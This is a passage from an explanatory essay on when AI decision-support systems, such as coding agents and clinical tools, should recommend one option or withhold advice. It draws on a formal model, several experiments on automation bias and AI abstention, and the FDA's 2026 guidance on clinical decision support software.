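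Some of the results hold far beyond this example. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a larger extra loss never makes people follow advice less often and never improves their decisions, and that in some settings any recommendation is worse than none. They also prove that, if "don't know" carries no extra loss, some rule for giving advice does at least as well as both the person alone and the algorithm alone. An algorithm that always answers "don't know" leaves people to decide as they would without it. One that always recommends its own best choice leads to decisions at least as good as the algorithm would make alone, because people who fear blame overrule it only when they have good reason to. The proof doesn't identify the best rule or guarantee that it beats both.

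The advice on how often to give each recommendation is less general. If people are especially reluctant to overrule one recommendation, the algorithm should give it less often, but the proof requires several further assumptions and covers only small extra losses. Only the example supports the claim that "don't know" helps more when people fear overruling advice.

Silence works differently if the tool would otherwise show a score. A "don't know" adds a third message to a tool that could send only two, but hiding a score of 5.2 out of 10 just removes information, so someone with no extra loss would choose worse without it. McLaughlin and Spiess show with a second example that hiding middling scores can still help people who treat a score as a recommendation. They also note that if people already see the full risk estimate, a recommendation adds no information and can only distort their choice.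 An agent that has told the developer how likely a crash is and how much harm it would do may therefore have little reason to add a label.

### More than two plans

In the two-action model, silence means the two actions are close. On a menu of four plans, it could mean all four are close, or that two are close and the other two are bad. In the second case, an unranked shortlist of the best two would give people information that silence does not. The model also takes the plans as given, whereas a plan generator writes them. Finally, the model assumes that people examine the options just as carefully after a recommendation, but the pilots who accepted the route to San Antonio did not. If marks make people search less, silence has a third benefit that the model leaves out.

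A person advised against one of several plans can choose any of the others, whereas with two options only one remains. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) examines this for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In one condition, an AI advised clinicians to avoid a particular treatment plan. In three of the six cases, that plan was actually a good one, and 4.1% of clinicians given the advice chose it, compared with 15.5% of those without AI. Plans adjacent to it were more likely to be optimal than the remaining plans (the odds were 2.9 times as high), so the harm depended partly on which plan clinicians chose instead. When the advice was correct, it made almost no difference, because only about 5% of clinicians would have chosen the plan without it.

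### How people interpret silence

The model's guarantee holds only if people treat silence as neutral. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) with 259 US clinicians who read real cases of acute breathing failure. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease can cause it, alone or together, and each needs its own treatment. An AI scored the likelihood of each cause. Some clinicians saw every score. For others, the researchers replaced the wrong scores and a few of the right ones with the message "the model defers to you".

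For the conditions with wrong scores, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw the scores. Hiding the scores recovered part of the loss. However, clinicians who saw the message failed to give a needed treatment more often than without AI, especially if they had never used AI at work. They may have taken the missing score to mean that the AI had found nothing, even though they all had to confirm beforehand that the AI might or might not have found the condition.

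The experiment also made withholding scores look more effective than it would be in practice, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which scores to hide. About 89% of the hidden scores were wrong. A real system has to predict which scores are wrong without knowing the diagnosis, so it will hide more correct scores and show more wrong ones.

Withholding advice in one case can also change how people respond to advice in the next. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment in which people made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or a retirement plan. Each question had four or five options, two of them good. Participants picked an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their answer. They never learned whether their answers were right.

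The AI advised half of the participants on every question. For the rest, it replied "No advice available" to two questions picked at random from questions three to six. The researchers told this group that the AI gives advice when it judges its input beneficial. On the last two questions, the AI always recommended a good option that the participant hadn't picked. The table shows how often the 455 people in the final sample switched to that option.

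| | AI always advised | AI was sometimes silent |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% in self-rated financial expertise (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The drop among everyone else was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two groups' reactions was (p = 0.016 with controls). Across all participants, acceptance was about 64% in both conditions, so a company that compared only the averages would have concluded that silence made no difference. The effect also depended on how expert people thought they were, though their accuracy before the advice didn't predict it.

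Withholding advice on some questions seems to have stopped self-rated experts from increasingly ignoring it on others. On questions they had first answered wrong, those who always received advice accepted it 56.7% of the time early on and 41.4% later. Among those who sometimes received none, acceptance rose from 60.6% to 67.2%. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to lower mental effort, which self-rated experts put at 2.1 on a five-point scale when the AI sometimes gave no advice, against 2.6 when it always did. But they estimate that lower effort accounts for only 2.3 percentage points of extra acceptance, so most of the 15-point rise remains unexplained.

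Another explanation is that where the silent AI made no recommendation, the constant one recommended the second good option, often contradicting a good choice. The number of disagreements didn't predict later acceptance among the self-rated experts, but there were too few of them to rule out this explanation. The session also lasted only 15 minutes.

All of the AI's advice was sound, so accepting it could never make an answer worse. With a less reliable system, keeping confident people receptive to advice could lead them to make more mistakes. Still, the result is a reason for a coding agent not to label every trivial choice, because a senior developer who has rejected 30 unnecessary labels may also ignore the label on a choice about billing.

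### Four rules for when to mark

In principle, a system should mark a plan when the expected improvement in the person's choice outweighs the time and attention the mark takes. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) proves that such a threshold is the best policy when the system can give people only a limited amount of information. On benchmark datasets, a system that learned when to disclose information did better than systems that always or never did. In two studies with people, letting the system decide when to disclose could work better than letting people ask, but the advantage varied between tasks. Most designers can't measure the value of each mark, so they need simpler rules.

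The first rule is to mark a plan only when it is far ahead of the second-best. This rule follows the model most closely, because when the top plans are close, leaving them unmarked does the least harm and private information is most likely to change which plan is best.

Marking only some choices can fail if the agent is poorly calibrated. Suppose the agent adds a label whenever it gives its top plan at least an 80% chance of being best. If it is calibrated, at most a fifth of the labels will be wrong, but if those plans are best only 55% of the time, nearly half will be wrong. Since models often rank options better than they estimate probabilities, the designer should set the cutoff from past results. If plans that led by at least two points on a ten-point scale turned out best 85% of the time, two points is a reasonable cutoff, whatever percentage the agent states.

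The margin also depends on what the developer wants. In the earlier choice between a fast version and a robust one, the fast version was better if a serious bug was no worse than about thirteen weeks of delay. If the developer has said that a bug would be as bad as two to five weeks of delay, the fast version is better across the whole range and the agent can mark it. If the range is five to twenty weeks, the agent should mark neither version and state the threshold. The agent should also compare groups of similar plans before it compares the plans within them, because two similar write-back designs may be almost tied while both are far better than write-through.

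The system should mark a preferred plan only in the kinds of case where it has outperformed the person choosing. When the person is the better judge, taking more of the system's advice can lower accuracy, and Berger and colleagues confirm this with a model.

Such records take a long time to build. If the system is right 70% of the time and the developer 60%, with independent errors, a company would need about 350 choices for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Few developers make that many similar choices, so the company would have to pool records from many people. It would also need choices made without a mark, and it would stop getting those once the system marked every choice of that kind. Leaving a random tenth of the menus unmarked would keep the comparison up to date.

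A chooser's average accuracy can hide the cases where they know more. In the earlier example, someone who was right 60% of the time overall was right 95% of the time when they had private information. The agent could ask "Do you know anything about this that isn't in the code?" and withhold its mark if the answer is yes. People who don't realise they have relevant information would still see the mark.

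Marking a preferred plan can help more when the developer has too little time to compare the options. Suppose the developer chooses correctly 60% of the time on a normal day but only 40% of the time in an outage. Following a system that is right 70% of the time would improve accuracy by 10 points on a normal day and 30 in an outage. But hurried people are also less able to notice a mistake, and emergencies may differ from the cases in the system's record. If the system is right only 35% of the time in outages, following it lowers accuracy by five points. The designer should test the system on emergencies in advance and shouldn't rush the developer with a countdown that the task doesn't need.

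If three of four plans would lose paid visits, an agent that presents all four as equals is withholding the most important fact about them. Stating the danger in each unsafe plan is better than just labeling the safe one. The sepsis experiment shows how effectively a mistaken warning can put people off a good plan. The agent may also have failed to write a second safe plan, so the developer should be able to ask for more.

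This rule makes the absence of a mark particularly easy to misread. Suppose only one plan is safe on a fifth of menus, and the agent detects this half the time and marks nothing otherwise. Among the unmarked menus, one in nine has only one safe plan (0.10 ÷ 0.90). A developer who assumes that no mark means every plan is safe, and picks at random from four plans, will choose an unsafe one on about 8% of unmarked menus.

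The other rules have a milder form of the same weakness. When the agent marks no option, a developer can't tell whether the reason is a close call, a poor record or a question of taste. The agent could state its reason, such as "these two are too close to rank", "I have no test results for this" or "this depends on how much a lost visit matters". Stating a reason didn't fully solve the problem in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, but their message gave the same vague reason every time. Designers should compare the choices people make from unmarked menus with those they make when the system is switched off, to see whether the absence of a mark affects them.

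### US guidance on medical software

US regulators already treat software that gives one recommendation differently from software that lists several. Under a 2016 law, software that supports a health professional's decisions can fall outside the definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It issued this guidance on January 29 to replace a January 6 version, which had replaced one from 2022. The guidance isn't legally binding, and it doesn't exempt software that gives recommendations to patients.

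The third criterion requires software to support a professional or provide recommendations. FDA accepts a list of options, including one in order of priority, but software that gives a single specific diagnosis or treatment does not meet the criterion. The 2026 guidance adds an exception under which FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

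Law firms describe this change differently. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) presents it as a change of course that lets software with a single recommendation count as a non-device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says that FDA hasn't changed its reading of the law and has only chosen not to enforce it in these cases. The text of the guidance supports Covington's account.

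The exception resembles the rule about marking a plan when only one is safe, but some of FDA's examples are broader than that. One is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, although several drugs could often be suitable. Another is a diagnostic program that usually lists several possibilities but may show just one when the alternatives are highly improbable, which is closer to the rule about large margins. Covington notes that FDA doesn't define how developers should judge whether a single recommendation is clinically appropriate. A developer with a badly calibrated model could easily decide that the alternatives are improbable when they aren't.

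FDA takes nearly the opposite view from the rule about marking when time is short. A program that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble can qualify for the exception, but one that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours can't. FDA reasons that people in a hurry rely too much on automated suggestions and can't review the basis for them. Its March webinar, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), explains that this concern now belongs to the fourth criterion, which requires that professionals can review a recommendation independently. Cooley objects that doctors make urgent decisions all the time, and that FDA supports its concern with a single paper from 2004. FDA still allows urgent recommendations, but it keeps the software under device regulation, which is a way of requiring evidence before doctors have to rely on it in a hurry.

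FDA's distinction depends on whether the professional sees alternatives, and it does not require the program to present them neutrally. A program that ranks six antibiotics meets the third criterion, while one that names only the top-ranked drug needs the exception, even though a busy doctor might prescribe the same drug after seeing either output.
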